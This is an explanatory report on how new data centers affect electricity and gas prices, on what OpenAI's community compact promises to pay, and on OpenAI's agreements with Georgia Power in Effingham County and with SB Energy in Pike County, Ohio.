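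The high prices have other explanations too. Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission cites the retirement of old power plants and the slow arrival of new ones, as well as growing demand. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own version of the model, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

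This criticism is compatible with the monitor's figures. Less data center demand would have lowered the price even under PJM's rules, and better rules could have lowered it even with the data centers. The two estimates may count some of the same dollars, so adding them together could overstate the total.

### Energy and fuel prices

A data center can raise the price of energy itself in much the same way, and can do so in many hours of the year because it runs around the clock. Under ordinary rules, it doesn't have to compensate other people for the added cost.

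In the Texas model, adding the data centers raised the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour under 2023 weather. This added 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to a household's costs, and the transmission charge of 0.52 cents brought the total to 1.64 cents. A home that uses 875 kilowatt-hours a month, about the national average, would pay $14 more a month during the summer, the season the model covers.

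The main version of the model allowed new gas capacity only where gas plants already stood. When Zhou and colleagues also allowed it next to the data centers, the household increase fell sharply, to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rose less.

The results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather was used. Modeling Texas's shortage pricing more realistically gave a smaller wholesale effect with 2023 weather (0.81 cents) but much larger ones with weather from the four earlier years (2.34 to 2.89 cents). Zhou and colleagues say they are not forecasting bills. Many of the 371 projects may never open, but that might reduce the effect on prices less than expected, because a quarter of the planned capacity produced 60% of the wholesale increase in the model.

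Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* that data centers can raise costs for homes and businesses even when they generate their own power and stay off the grid. When their plants burn natural gas, they push up its price for everyone who heats with gas or buys electricity made from it. Nobody could trace such an increase to a single data center, and no utility commission regulates it.

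The size of the fuel effect is uncertain. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) roughly estimates that generating electricity for data centers used only about 2% of the gas consumed in the US in 2024. Watten, Bistline and Blanford, who wrote the paper, expected little effect on prices, partly because exports connect American gas to a much larger world market. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed export terminals to full capacity. While that lasts, extra US demand has more effect on the domestic price.

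### What happened to prices through 2024

For most of the past decade, data centers do not appear to have raised residential electricity prices. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle Group, found that retail prices tended to fall in states where demand grew and rise in states where it shrank. Having many data centers did not appear to change this pattern, which the study attributes to the fairly low cost of new supply at the time. Most states were below the break-even point in the illustrative utility example.

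A correlation like this can mislead, because data center developers look for places with cheap power. If they're good at predicting where prices will stay low, data centers will seem to keep prices down even when they have no effect.

Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highway system. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centers tend to follow the cables. The plan should have no effect of its own on today's electricity prices, once the study has adjusted for each state's population and economic output. The researchers could therefore use the length of planned highway in each state to isolate differences in data center capacity that were unrelated to expected power prices.

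The study found that data centers reduced residential electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Its main estimate is a coefficient of −0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.121 to −0.014. The coefficient applies to a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of data center capacity, so each doubling of capacity lowers prices by about 2.4%, not the 3.5% the study reports. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the effect was about half as large.

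There are reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. Each state's planned highway length is fixed, so the method compares different states in the same region, and anything else that varies with highway length, such as terrain, could distort the result. The link between highways and data centers is also statistically weak in the main version of the analysis, although the confidence interval accounts for this. Simpler comparisons gave effects much closer to zero. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. The study is good evidence that data centers did not cause a large price increase in those years, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices.

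Researchers at Rutgers University combined data on household electricity spending in 22,834 ZIP codes across 24 states with the locations of 2,277 data centers, for 2014 to 2024. Garimella reports that having a data center nearby raised a typical bill by about $2.09 a month, but that the effect vanished when they added further controls and compared whole utility territories. One reason is that a utility spreads its costs over everyone it serves, so people next door to a data center pay the same rates as people fifty miles away.

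### Why the studies disagree

The studies of past prices stop in 2024, before the big increase in PJM's capacity price reached customers in June 2025, so the two sets of results cover different periods and don't contradict each other. Many of the largest AI campuses are also too new to have affected the earlier data. The Rutgers team found that a new data center takes four to five years to influence local bills.

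The capacity effect would be hard to detect by comparing places, even with newer data. When a regional auction raises the price in both New Jersey and Virginia, comparing the two states won't reveal much of the increase, because both have it. Comparisons of neighboring ZIP codes have the same problem. Watten and colleagues looked for effects that spill over from one state to the next, but their method had too little statistical power for that test to be conclusive.

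The results also depend on what the researchers hold constant. The market monitor estimates what a particular auction would have cost with less demand and the same power plants on offer. Over a longer period, lower prices would have led some owners to close plants or cancel new ones, so the lasting effect of data centers is probably smaller than the monitor's figures. Watten and colleagues studied changes over a decade, which gave utilities time to build. Their result depends on new supply being cheap enough and arriving soon enough, and they warn that the effect could reverse now that gas turbines are on back order and transformers are scarce.

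The studies also measure different things. Average residential rates include the cost of old plants and wires, which data centers don't affect, so they move less than auction prices. A household's bill also depends on its usage, so a hot summer can raise the bill even if the rate stays the same. The monitor estimates wholesale costs, and long-term contracts delay some of those costs or keep them from reaching customers at all. The Texas study estimates a cost per kilowatt-hour for one kind of household in one season, based on a forecast that may be wrong.

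The recent figures from PJM and the Texas model are more relevant to OpenAI's plans than the averages from 2015 to 2024. Those averages cover a decade in which data centers of all kinds added about 21 gigawatts nationwide. The Ohio project alone would add at least 8 gigawatts by 2032, in a market that is already short of capacity. A developer's promise to pay for infrastructure can also leave much of the increase to households. In the Texas model, they would still face about two-thirds of it even if the data centers paid the entire cost of the transmission upgrades.

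## What does OpenAI promise to pay for, and at which sites?

OpenAI promises to pay for the electricity its future sites use and for the infrastructure needed to supply them. The promise clearly covers a site's own substation and power line, and it probably covers upgrades elsewhere on the grid. It does not appear to cover the higher market prices that other customers pay because of OpenAI's demand. The promise applies only to sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, and most of the sites it has announced don't seem to qualify.

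### The wording

In its announcement, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), OpenAI says it will pay "the full cost of the electricity we use" and of "the infrastructure needed to serve us." It also says it will provide financial assurances "before major spending begins," to protect other customers if a project "is delayed, reduced, or canceled."

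OpenAI will repeat these commitments in a local compact for each site. Those compacts can name the specific lines and substations that OpenAI will pay for.

### Electricity and site equipment

This part of the promise requires more than paying an electricity bill, as every customer does. Utilities sometimes attract large customers with special contracts, as Martin and Peskoe explained, and the price may not cover the cost of serving them. OpenAI could not accept such a discount and still pay "the full cost." Outsiders would struggle to check, though, because OpenAI says it will publish each site's electricity use, which won't reveal the price.

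The substation and connecting line at each site are plainly "needed to serve us," so OpenAI would have to pay for them to keep its word, even where the rules don't require it. This could make a real difference in the PJM states, where the Union of Concerned Scientists found utilities passing such costs on to all their customers.

### Shared transmission lines

The pledge probably also covers upgrades farther from the site. Deutscher interprets it as covering grid upgrades such as new overhead power lines. If a utility builds a line only because OpenAI is coming, the line is needed to serve OpenAI even if it is fifty miles away.

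It is less clear how much OpenAI would owe for a line that other customers also use. Suppose a utility builds a $500 million line and OpenAI takes up 40% of its capacity. Read literally, "the full cost" of the infrastructure is $500 million, but OpenAI could argue that its full share is $200 million. If the utility would never have built the line without OpenAI, other customers avoid paying for it only if OpenAI pays the whole $500 million. If the utility would have needed the line a few years later anyway, a figure in between seems fair, though the exact amount could be disputed.

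In Texas, a data center that cuts its power use during the four summer peaks also avoids much of its transmission charge. OpenAI could therefore follow the state's rules, keep its promise to be flexible, and still pay far less than the full cost of the network it relies on. To cover the full cost, OpenAI would have to pay more than the rules require, and Texas would need a way to pass the extra money on to other customers.

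### New power plants

OpenAI doesn't mention power plants in its two sentences. A utility commission could reasonably read the promise to include them and hold OpenAI to it, since a plant is infrastructure and in January OpenAI listed "incremental generation" among the things it might fund. But a new plant serves the whole system, so OpenAI could also say that it pays for generation through its electricity rate, as other customers do.

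This ambiguity matters most where a regulated utility owns the power plants, as in Georgia. A large plant usually costs far more than the substation and line that connect one data center, and how the promise is interpreted could decide who pays for the plant.

### Market prices

In a competitive market, OpenAI would pay for its own capacity and energy, either directly or through a supplier. Its promise to pay for "the electricity we use" clearly covers those charges, but does not clearly cover the increase in other customers' costs caused by OpenAI's demand. In the invented capacity market described earlier, a new 1,000-megawatt customer paid about $44 million a year for its own capacity, which the promise would cover, and raised other customers' costs by $730 million.

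The promise doesn't clearly cover the $730 million, though an economist might count it as part of the full cost of OpenAI's electricity. The amount doesn't appear on any bill, and paying it back would require an agreed estimate of what the price would have been without OpenAI and a way to send money to customers of many different utilities. OpenAI would probably have mentioned such an unusual obligation if it meant to take it on. Its August announcement about Ohio also suggests a narrow reading, since it refers to paying "project-specific energy and infrastructure costs." It's also unclear whether the promise covers increases in natural gas prices.

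OpenAI could still limit its effect on prices without compensating anyone. It could pay for new power plants that would not otherwise be built, adding supply along with demand. It could also reduce its power use at busy times, as it has promised. If the 1,000-megawatt customer could reliably drop 400 megawatts during a shortage, the region would need to buy only about 600 megawatts of extra capacity for it. But this would lower the capacity price only if the grid operator included the reduction in its forecast before the auction, which it is unlikely to do for a voluntary promise with no stated amount.

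### Early closure

The second sentence covers projects that are late, smaller than planned or canceled. A data center that opens on schedule, runs for ten years and then closes doesn't clearly fit any of those categories. "Reduced" might include it, but the word more naturally describes a change of plan.

The gap could be expensive because grid equipment lasts so long. If customers pay off a substation evenly over 40 years, they still owe half its cost after 20. Data center leases tend to be shorter than that, and the chips inside become outdated much sooner. A long contract with a minimum bill and an exit fee would address this risk more directly than an assurance that ends once the data center opens.

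### How financial assurance works

Financial assurance is money, or a creditworthy party's promise of money, that a utility can collect if a customer doesn't pay what it owes. The simplest kind is a cash deposit. It protects other customers best because the utility already holds the money, but the developer can't use that cash for anything else.

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the utility if the utility presents certain documents, such as a statement that the customer has defaulted. The bank generally has to pay even if the customer is bankrupt. It charges the customer an annual fee and may demand collateral if the customer's finances are weak. Many letters last only a year, so a careful utility reserves the right to collect the money if the bank decides not to renew.

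Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and that company signs the contract with the utility. If the site company runs out of money, the utility usually can't collect from the parent company unless the parent has guaranteed the contract. A parent guarantee ties up no cash, but it protects the utility only as far as the parent can pay.

OpenAI's sentence on financial assurances specifies no form, amount or duration. The amount alone could vary enormously. Take again the illustrative utility with a peak demand of 4,000 megawatts and fixed costs of $800 million a year. Suppose it builds equipment for a 1,000-megawatt data center, which adds $300 million a year, and the developer then cancels. The original customers now have to cover all of it:

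$1,100 million ÷ 4,000 megawatts = $275 per kilowatt

A home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay $825 a year instead of $600. If the charge stayed at $200 per kilowatt, customers would pay only $800 million a year, and the other $300 million would have to come from somewhere else.

Collateral of $300 million would therefore protect customers for one year, after which the charge would return to about $275. Protecting them for five years would take about $1.5 billion, ignoring interest and the slow decline in costs as the equipment ages. To protect customers permanently, the collateral would have to pay off the equipment. If the equipment costs customers 9.5% of its purchase price in the first year, as in the earlier substation example, $300 million a year corresponds to about $3.2 billion of equipment. The utility would need less collateral if it could find another large customer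 or use some of the equipment elsewhere.

Either $300 million or $3.2 billion would count as "financial assurances" from OpenAI, so customers' protection will depend on the amount in each utility contract.

### Why the timing matters

OpenAI's promise to provide the assurances "before major spending begins" is one of the more useful parts of the compact. Before a utility starts spending, it can refuse to build unless it gets collateral. It loses that leverage as it installs the equipment. A developer that has run out of money can't hand over billions of dollars, and one that is about to cancel has little reason to.

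The phrase "major spending" still needs a definition. Presumably it refers to the utility's spending, but utilities may order transformers and turbines years before construction starts, and they can lose money if they cancel. If the phrase means construction, other customers would bear that early risk. One solution is to increase the collateral in steps, so that it always covers what the utility has spent or can no longer avoid spending.

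If PJM buys capacity for a data center that never opens, even well-timed collateral would not compensate customers across the region. For example, a letter of credit held by one utility in Ohio would not repay households in New Jersey.

### Can OpenAI afford the guarantee?

OpenAI's finances matter most if it offers a parent guarantee. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and it needs investors or lenders to cover the difference. OpenAI said in August that it would fund its Ohio lease from business growth and "capital raised from investors."

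Posting $3.2 billion in cash for the illustrative data center would take nearly a third of that quarter's revenue. A letter of credit would instead cost OpenAI $64 million a year if a bank charged 2% annually, although the bank might also want some cash as security.

A parent guarantee would be cheaper still, but it could fail just when customers needed it. OpenAI would be most likely to cancel data centers if demand for AI fell short of expectations or investors stopped providing money, and either would also leave it less able to pay what it had guaranteed. It might also cancel several sites at once, leaving utilities in different states trying to collect from the same company. With a deposit or a letter of credit from a sound bank, other customers wouldn't have to depend on OpenAI's success.

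The Ohio project already relies on a stronger company, Nvidia, which makes the chips, for credit support for the land, power and buildings needed for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. This suggests that the project's backers wanted more security than SB Energy and OpenAI could offer alone. The support helps finance construction but is not a guarantee to ratepayers. Nvidia's income also depends heavily on AI spending, so a slump in that spending would hurt Nvidia too.

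### Which sites qualify

The compact applies only to a "future compute campus OpenAI owns and operates." OpenAI usually names its partners at a site but not the legal owner, so some judgments in this table are tentative.

| Site | Other companies and their roles | Does the compact appear to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe (developer), Oracle (cloud provider) | No |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle (partner) | Probably not |
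| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle (partner) | Probably not |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage (developer), Oracle (partner) | Probably not |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital (developer), Oracle (partner) | Probably not |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft (builder and provider) | Probably not |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (co-developer) | Unclear |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy (developer, owner and operator) | No |
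| Effingham County, Georgia | None named as owner or developer | Probably |

The Abilene site is already running, so it would not count as a future site even if OpenAI bought it. In Saline, Related Digital is developing the data center for Oracle and OpenAI, so OpenAI looks more like a customer than an owner. OpenAI says it is developing the Milam County campus with SB Energy, so either company could end up owning it.

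The Ohio site is the most clearly excluded, because OpenAI will only lease it. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes OpenAI as a tenant.

Georgia is the best candidate. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center* (Collins, 2026) presents the site as OpenAI's own investment. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has its own agreement with Georgia Power, and Sataua reports that OpenAI describes its $80 million in community commitments there as going beyond its tax payments. An owner would normally make arrangements like these, but they don't prove who will hold title to the buildings. The site probably counts as a "future" campus because it is still being planned, although OpenAI announced it before publishing the compact.

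If Georgia is the only announced site that qualifies, the compact covers 3.2 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the total from the Ohio project and the US capacity OpenAI had secured by April. This comparison is rough because the Ohio figure excludes cooling and the others may not. The share would grow if OpenAI built more of its own sites.

### What protects customers at the other sites

Other companies have promised to pay certain costs at some sites that the compact leaves out. OpenAI described several of these arrangements in January. In Port Washington, Oracle and Vantage are working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new generation, including solar power and batteries. The developers would underwrite all the investment in power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, which was still only proposed then.

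In Saline, the utility DTE Energy would supply the data center from existing resources and a new battery installation that the project pays for. The project would also contribute to the grid's fixed costs, which could reduce what other customers pay. OpenAI says only that this structure "is designed to help ensure" that existing customers see no effect on their supply or rates.

SB Energy plans to fund and build enough generation and storage to provide most of the power for the Milam County site. The rest would presumably come from the Texas grid. At Mount Pleasant, Microsoft has its own community commitments, which OpenAI says apply to the data centers Microsoft builds for it.

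Customers near these sites may have as much protection as customers in Georgia, or more, depending on each utility's rate or contract. But they would have to rely on Oracle, Vantage, Related Digital, SB Energy or Microsoft to honor the terms, and the arrangements differ from site to site.

### What OpenAI says about sites it doesn't own

OpenAI's commitment covers only "the campuses we own and operate." Its announcement ends by saying that people "should be able to count on" the same commitments wherever developers build AI infrastructure, but OpenAI presents this as a belief about the industry. It wants new laws for everyone else's sites, and EconoTimes reports that it proposed rules that would protect residents regardless of who builds nearby.

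At the sites it uses, OpenAI doesn't have to wait for legislation. A tenant that agrees to rent about 8 gigawatts for 20 years has a lot of influence over the developer, so OpenAI could refuse to sign a lease unless the developer accepted the compact's terms on electricity and financial assurances.

OpenAI has already promised somewhat more in Ohio than the national compact does. In August, it said it would help write an Ohio Community Compact with "specific, public measures," even though SB Energy will own and operate the site. It also said that ratepayers in Ohio and the rest of the region would not pay for grid upgrades and new transmission lines. So a site can have a local compact without meeting the national compact's conditions, but OpenAI has not promised one for every leased site.

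OpenAI has also used broader language in Texas. In an August 7 letter to Governor Abbott, OpenAI (2026) offered to give the state and local communities accurate and timely information about "our projects," including their electricity use and infrastructure investments. All three Texas sites in the table involve partners, so the offer would mean little unless "our projects" includes partner-built sites. Offering this information wouldn't require OpenAI to pay for anything.

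Ownership can also change after a data center opens. Companies sometimes sell a finished building to investors and lease it back to free up cash, and OpenAI's losses give it a reason to consider this. The company has promised residents a local contact "throughout the life of the campus," which suggests that it expects its commitments to last. A local compact could make sure they survive a sale by requiring any buyer to take on the same obligations, and a utility could require the collateral to stay in place until the buyer had posted its own.

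## What has OpenAI agreed to in Georgia and Ohio?

In Georgia, OpenAI has contracted to buy 3.2 gigawatts of power from Georgia Power for a data center in Effingham County. It has agreed to pay what it costs to serve the site and to let the utility cut its supply by up to 1 gigawatt when demand is high. In Ohio, OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity from SB Energy, which will pay for the grid upgrades. Households in Georgia have more detailed protection than those in Ohio, but much of it comes from Georgia Power, and the full contract is secret.

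### What Georgia's rules require

Georgia Power will deliver the 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). The campus, which OpenAI calls Project Camellia, would be the largest single user of electricity in the state. OpenAI told residents in July that the campus would not raise their rates. It also said that under the state commission's rules, its costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers."

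That goes a little further than the rules. The commission adopted them in 2025 for new customers that need 100 megawatts or more. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, quotes the main terms in a letter to the commission. Each month the customer pays the ordinary rate or a minimum bill, whichever is higher. Georgia Power is supposed to set the minimum bill high enough to recover the cost of the plants and transmission lines it needs to serve that customer. If a data center's minimum bill is $30 million a month and the power it uses would cost only $20 million at the ordinary rate, it owes $30 million. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum bill for every month left in the contract.

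Georgia Power has broad discretion over each contract, which the commission's order requires it to use "in a manner designed to protect existing customers" from the costs of new ones. But the commission still decides, in later rate cases, how to divide the cost of shared power plants. The current method is based on each customer class's demand in the busiest hour of every month. NRDC warns that this method could assign roughly half the cost of the new plants to households, even if a data center was the reason for building them. A December 2025 settlement should reduce that share because, according to Mondaq, it requires Georgia Power to allocate "significant costs" of its new plants, though not necessarily all, to large customers in the next rate case.

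### The August agreement

Commission staff have 30 days to object to a large customer's contract. If they don't, the contract takes effect without a vote by the five elected commissioners. Georgia Power submitted OpenAI's contract on July 15. Kann (2026) reports in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* that Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, said on August 13 that staff would object unless the company agreed to changes. The objection would have been the first under the 2025 rules. Georgia Power extended the review to August 26, and staff approved the contract that afternoon.

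In return, Georgia Power made a new promise, set out in a joint statement filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). If a large data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 megawatts to cover the resulting shortfall over the rest of the contract's term. Slightly simplified, the shortfall is:

shortfall = forecast cost of serving all large data centers − their revenue − termination payments − savings from reusing the capacity

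Suppose the forecast cost over all the contracts is $60 billion and, after one data center leaves, the expected revenue is $54 billion, a shortfall of $6 billion. The departing company pays $3 billion in termination charges, and Georgia Power recovers $1 billion by selling the spare capacity. Georgia Power can't charge households for the remaining $2 billion. The commission could charge it to other large customers or leave Georgia Power's shareholders to absorb it.

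This promise's big advantage over a guarantee from OpenAI is that it would survive OpenAI's bankruptcy. One gap is that the formula uses forecast costs, so if the new plants cost $5 billion more than Georgia Power expected, the shortfall would not include the extra cost. That could easily happen. In 2025, commission staff testified that delays and cost overruns were a concern at the new plants, and contractors with no experience of such projects had won some of the battery work, according to AJC (2025).

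The promise also covers only the initial term of each contract. Georgia Power says its agreement with OpenAI lasts 25 years. If customers pay off a plant evenly over 40 years, they still owe 37.5% of its cost after 25 years. John Wilson, an expert witness for NRDC and its allies, has warned that future customers could have to pay this kind of remainder if the data center doesn't renew and nobody replaces it.

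How much OpenAI would owe if it left is in dispute. Peter Hubbard, a Democratic commissioner who was running for a full term, said in June that loopholes in the 2025 rules let a company make only four years of payments instead of 15. He later said that OpenAI could get out of its contract early and that "the dollars aren't there to go to the end," according to The Current (2026), a news site in coastal Georgia. His claim is hard to reconcile with the order NRDC quotes, under which a departing customer owes every remaining minimum bill. Hubbard had seen the contract's terms, unlike most of his critics, but the public can't check his account. Fitz Johnson, his Republican opponent, called Georgia's protections among the strongest in the country and said that the commission has to enforce them.

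### The promised $15 a month

Georgia Power also promised that revenue from large customers would put "downward pressure" of at least $15 a month on a typical household's bill from 2029 through 2031, up from an earlier promise of $8.50. The $15 is measured against what the bill would otherwise have been, so the bill could still rise. If fuel or storm repairs added $20 a month, the household would pay $5 more.

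The promise changes a number in Georgia Power's next rate case. The company's base rates are frozen through 2028, and in July of that year it will propose new ones. It has agreed that its proposal will assume at least a fixed amount of revenue from large customers for three years. If less comes in, it can't make up the difference by lowering that figure. Georgia Power projects $950 million a year in this revenue, or $2.847 billion over the three years, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. But the increase to $15 applies only to the extent that staff approve enough large contracts to cover the capacity Georgia Power is already building.

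Reactions to the deal were mixed. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reports that Liz Coyle, who runs the nonprofit Georgia Watch, saw some benefits for ratepayers but called the letter "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs reach them later. Georgia Conservation Voters said the deal "might represent the cutting edge of data center regulation in this country" if a majority of commissioners enforce it in 2028. Alicia Johnson, the Democratic commissioner whose district includes Effingham County, supported the agreement after pressing for more scrutiny, The Current reports. The Sierra Club called the agreement a step forward but wanted commissioners to have a say in future contracts (*Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, 2026).

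### What Georgia Power is building

In December 2025, the commission voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers and other large new customers. Construction would cost $16.3 billion, but commission staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the utility's profit (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's 3,200 megawatts is about a third of that capacity, but the commission approved the plants seven months before OpenAI announced its campus. Georgia Power was building for a group of customers. According to its public filing, it had commitments for 12,400 megawatts from 31 customers by the end of March 2026 and added another 3,200 megawatts in April. That makes it hard to attribute any one plant to OpenAI, which is the tracing problem described earlier. It also explains why the August agreement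 treats all large data centers as one pool. If one leaves, strong revenue from the others can offset the loss before anyone has to calculate a shortfall.

Georgia Power has agreed to cover the cost of the new plants from 2029 through 2031 if the expected demand doesn't appear, according to T&D World, though the plants should run for decades after that. Some of the construction could be close to OpenAI's site in Effingham County, where Georgia Power has proposed two gas-fired units at Plant McIntosh, according to the Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion* (2026).

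### Cutting power when demand is high

OpenAI can reduce the need for new power plants by using less power when demand is highest. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Georgia Power can cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, about 31% of the total. It calls this one of the country's largest such commitments by a single facility.

If Georgia Power can count on OpenAI to cut its demand to 2,200 megawatts in those hours, it can build roughly 1,000 megawatts less capacity. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt for a gas plant, that saves $2 billion in construction. At the same 9.5% first-year charge as in the substation example, customers would owe $190 million less in the first year.

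OpenAI may get much of this saving, since it is supposed to pay for the plants it makes necessary. Georgia Power could also charge OpenAI a lower price in return for cutting its power use. Under the December settlement, the utility is to discuss "cost saving opportunities" with flexible customers, though neither company has announced a discount for OpenAI. Households benefit mainly if the cuts free up power for them during a shortage, or if OpenAI's payments fall by less than Georgia Power's costs.

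A data center can reduce its demand for power by doing less computing. OpenAI can save the progress of a training run and pause it, or slow down the chips. Work with no deadline, such as processing a large batch of documents, can wait until night. People asking ChatGPT questions won't wait that long, but OpenAI can send their questions to a data center in another state. These measures leave chips idle or underused, so OpenAI has a reason to keep the cuts short.

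Batteries let the chips keep running. Replacing 1,000 megawatts for four hours takes 4,000 megawatt-hours of storage, and the batteries then have to recharge, which is a problem in a cold spell that lasts for days. On-site generators can run as long as they have fuel, but they bring exhaust and noise to the neighborhood. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which of these methods it will use.

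In their announcements, the companies also don't say how often Georgia Power can call for a cut, how long a cut can last, how much warning OpenAI gets, or what OpenAI owes if it fails to comply. These terms matter because a right to cut power for 20 hours a year, for example, won't replace a power plant if the grid is short for 60. Georgia Power filed the signed contract, for 3,210 megawatts, as a trade secret "in its entirety" (Haswell, 2026, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*), but agreed to publish a summary.

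### How much new demand could the grid take?

The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study. Norris and colleagues examined nine years of hourly demand in 22 regions that together account for about 95% of the country's peak. They added a constant new load to each region and calculated how often that load would have to shrink to keep total demand below the region's past seasonal peaks. They reasoned that a grid built to meet those peaks has spare capacity in nearly every other hour.

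| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

These are small sacrifices. If Georgia Power cut OpenAI's supply by the full 1,000 megawatts for 100 hours a year, OpenAI would lose 100,000 megawatt-hours out of a possible 28 million, or about 0.36%.

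The Duke estimate is a first approximation that leaves out transmission limits. A region can have plenty of spare generation but lack the lines to carry it to a particular county. The study also assumes the new load can shrink as far as necessary, whereas OpenAI has agreed to cut its load by at most 31%. Georgia Power must still be able to supply the remaining 2,200 megawatts at every peak.

Georgia may also have too many data centers to power through flexibility alone. Norris and colleagues found room for about 8 gigawatts in the territory of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, if new customers gave up 0.5% of their energy. That territory also includes parts of Alabama and Mississippi. Georgia Power's own large customers had committed to nearly twice that much by the end of April. Some of them may never build, but even by that estimate, the company would need new plants if most of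 them did.

There is some evidence that AI data centers can make such cuts. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a test in Phoenix in which software lowered the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. The software slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate delay and protected the rest. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI would have to cut thousands of times as much power, and do it whenever the utility asked over 25 years.

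### Pike County, Ohio

The Ohio project covers private land and federal land at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium for weapons and reactors. Gaseous diffusion took enormous amounts of electricity, which probably helps explain why the utility AEP can supply the first 800 megawatts largely with its existing equipment. New power plants will supply the rest, and at least some of them will burn natural gas.

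SB Energy has promised to pay for the grid upgrades, but OpenAI's August announcement didn't specify who would build or finance the power plants. In Ohio's competitive market, the plants' owners bear the risk of overbuilding, so the greater risk for households is timing. If the data center's first 800 megawatts come online in 2028 and the new plants open later, the project will add to demand in the PJM region before it adds any supply. Unlike the Georgia announcement, the Ohio one doesn't include a commitment to reduce power use at busy times, which would have eased this problem.

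The national compact doesn't cover the site because SB Energy will own and operate it, although OpenAI and Nvidia will work together on design and testing. OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity is ready to lease. If construction stalls, SB Energy and its backers will bear the cost at first, so their promise to protect ratepayers matters more than OpenAI's.

Besides the planned Ohio Community Compact, OpenAI has promised an annual report on local hiring, community spending, and water and energy use. In Georgia, it promised an annual public audit by an independent firm. An audit is better because an outside auditor can find failures that a company might leave out of its own report.

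Effingham probably meets the national compact's conditions. But in July OpenAI said it still had to work out the "financing, and operating model", among other things, so a partner could own or run part of the project.

### Money for the two communities

OpenAI has promised Effingham County $80 million over the life of the project, on top of its taxes. The first major grant is $4.8 million, or about $340 per student, for free school meals for all 14,000 students in the district. It pays for breakfast and lunch during the 2026–27 school year only, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals*. Spread over 25 years, the $80 million comes to $3.2 million a year, which would not cover the annual cost of the meals.

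In Pike County, OpenAI and SB Energy have each promised $40 million. Families there named childcare as a priority, Sataua reports, and the two companies have committed $6 million to it.

These sums are small compared with the cost of the projects. County leaders value the Effingham campus at $20 billion, and an OpenAI executive has estimated more than $30 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). The fund is therefore between 0.25% and 0.4% of the cost. If the Ohio project cost as much per gigawatt, it would cost $50 billion to $75 billion, and the $80 million there would be less than 0.2% of that. OpenAI is also offering college students anywhere in each state $100 in credits for Codex, its coding tool. The credits are worth up to $71 million in Georgia and $84 million in Ohio, but they will cost OpenAI less if some students don't use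 them.

Taxes matter far more to a county budget than OpenAI's fund does. OpenAI expects to be Effingham's largest taxpayer, and Commissioner Roger Burdette says a property tax agreement will let the county reduce and perhaps eliminate taxes on owner-occupied homes. Such agreements often set a company's payments below the ordinary tax. A 1% tax on $20 billion of property would raise $200 million a year, so halving it would cost the public $100 million a year, which is more than OpenAI's entire fund provides.

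OpenAI expects the Ohio project to generate "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes over its lifetime. That is surprisingly little for a project of this size, since a 1% tax on $50 billion would raise $500 million every year. This is partly because Ohio doesn't charge property tax on most business equipment, and chips make up much of a data center's value.

### The dispute in Effingham County

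Many residents were angry about the secrecy before they knew the deal's terms. The land was already zoned for industry, so the project needed no public review, and officials negotiated with OpenAI for months before the company announced the site in July. Residents later pressed commissioners about electricity, water, noise and transparency. They also objected to a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands and to the county's decision to schedule its vote on the site plan for Election Day, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026).

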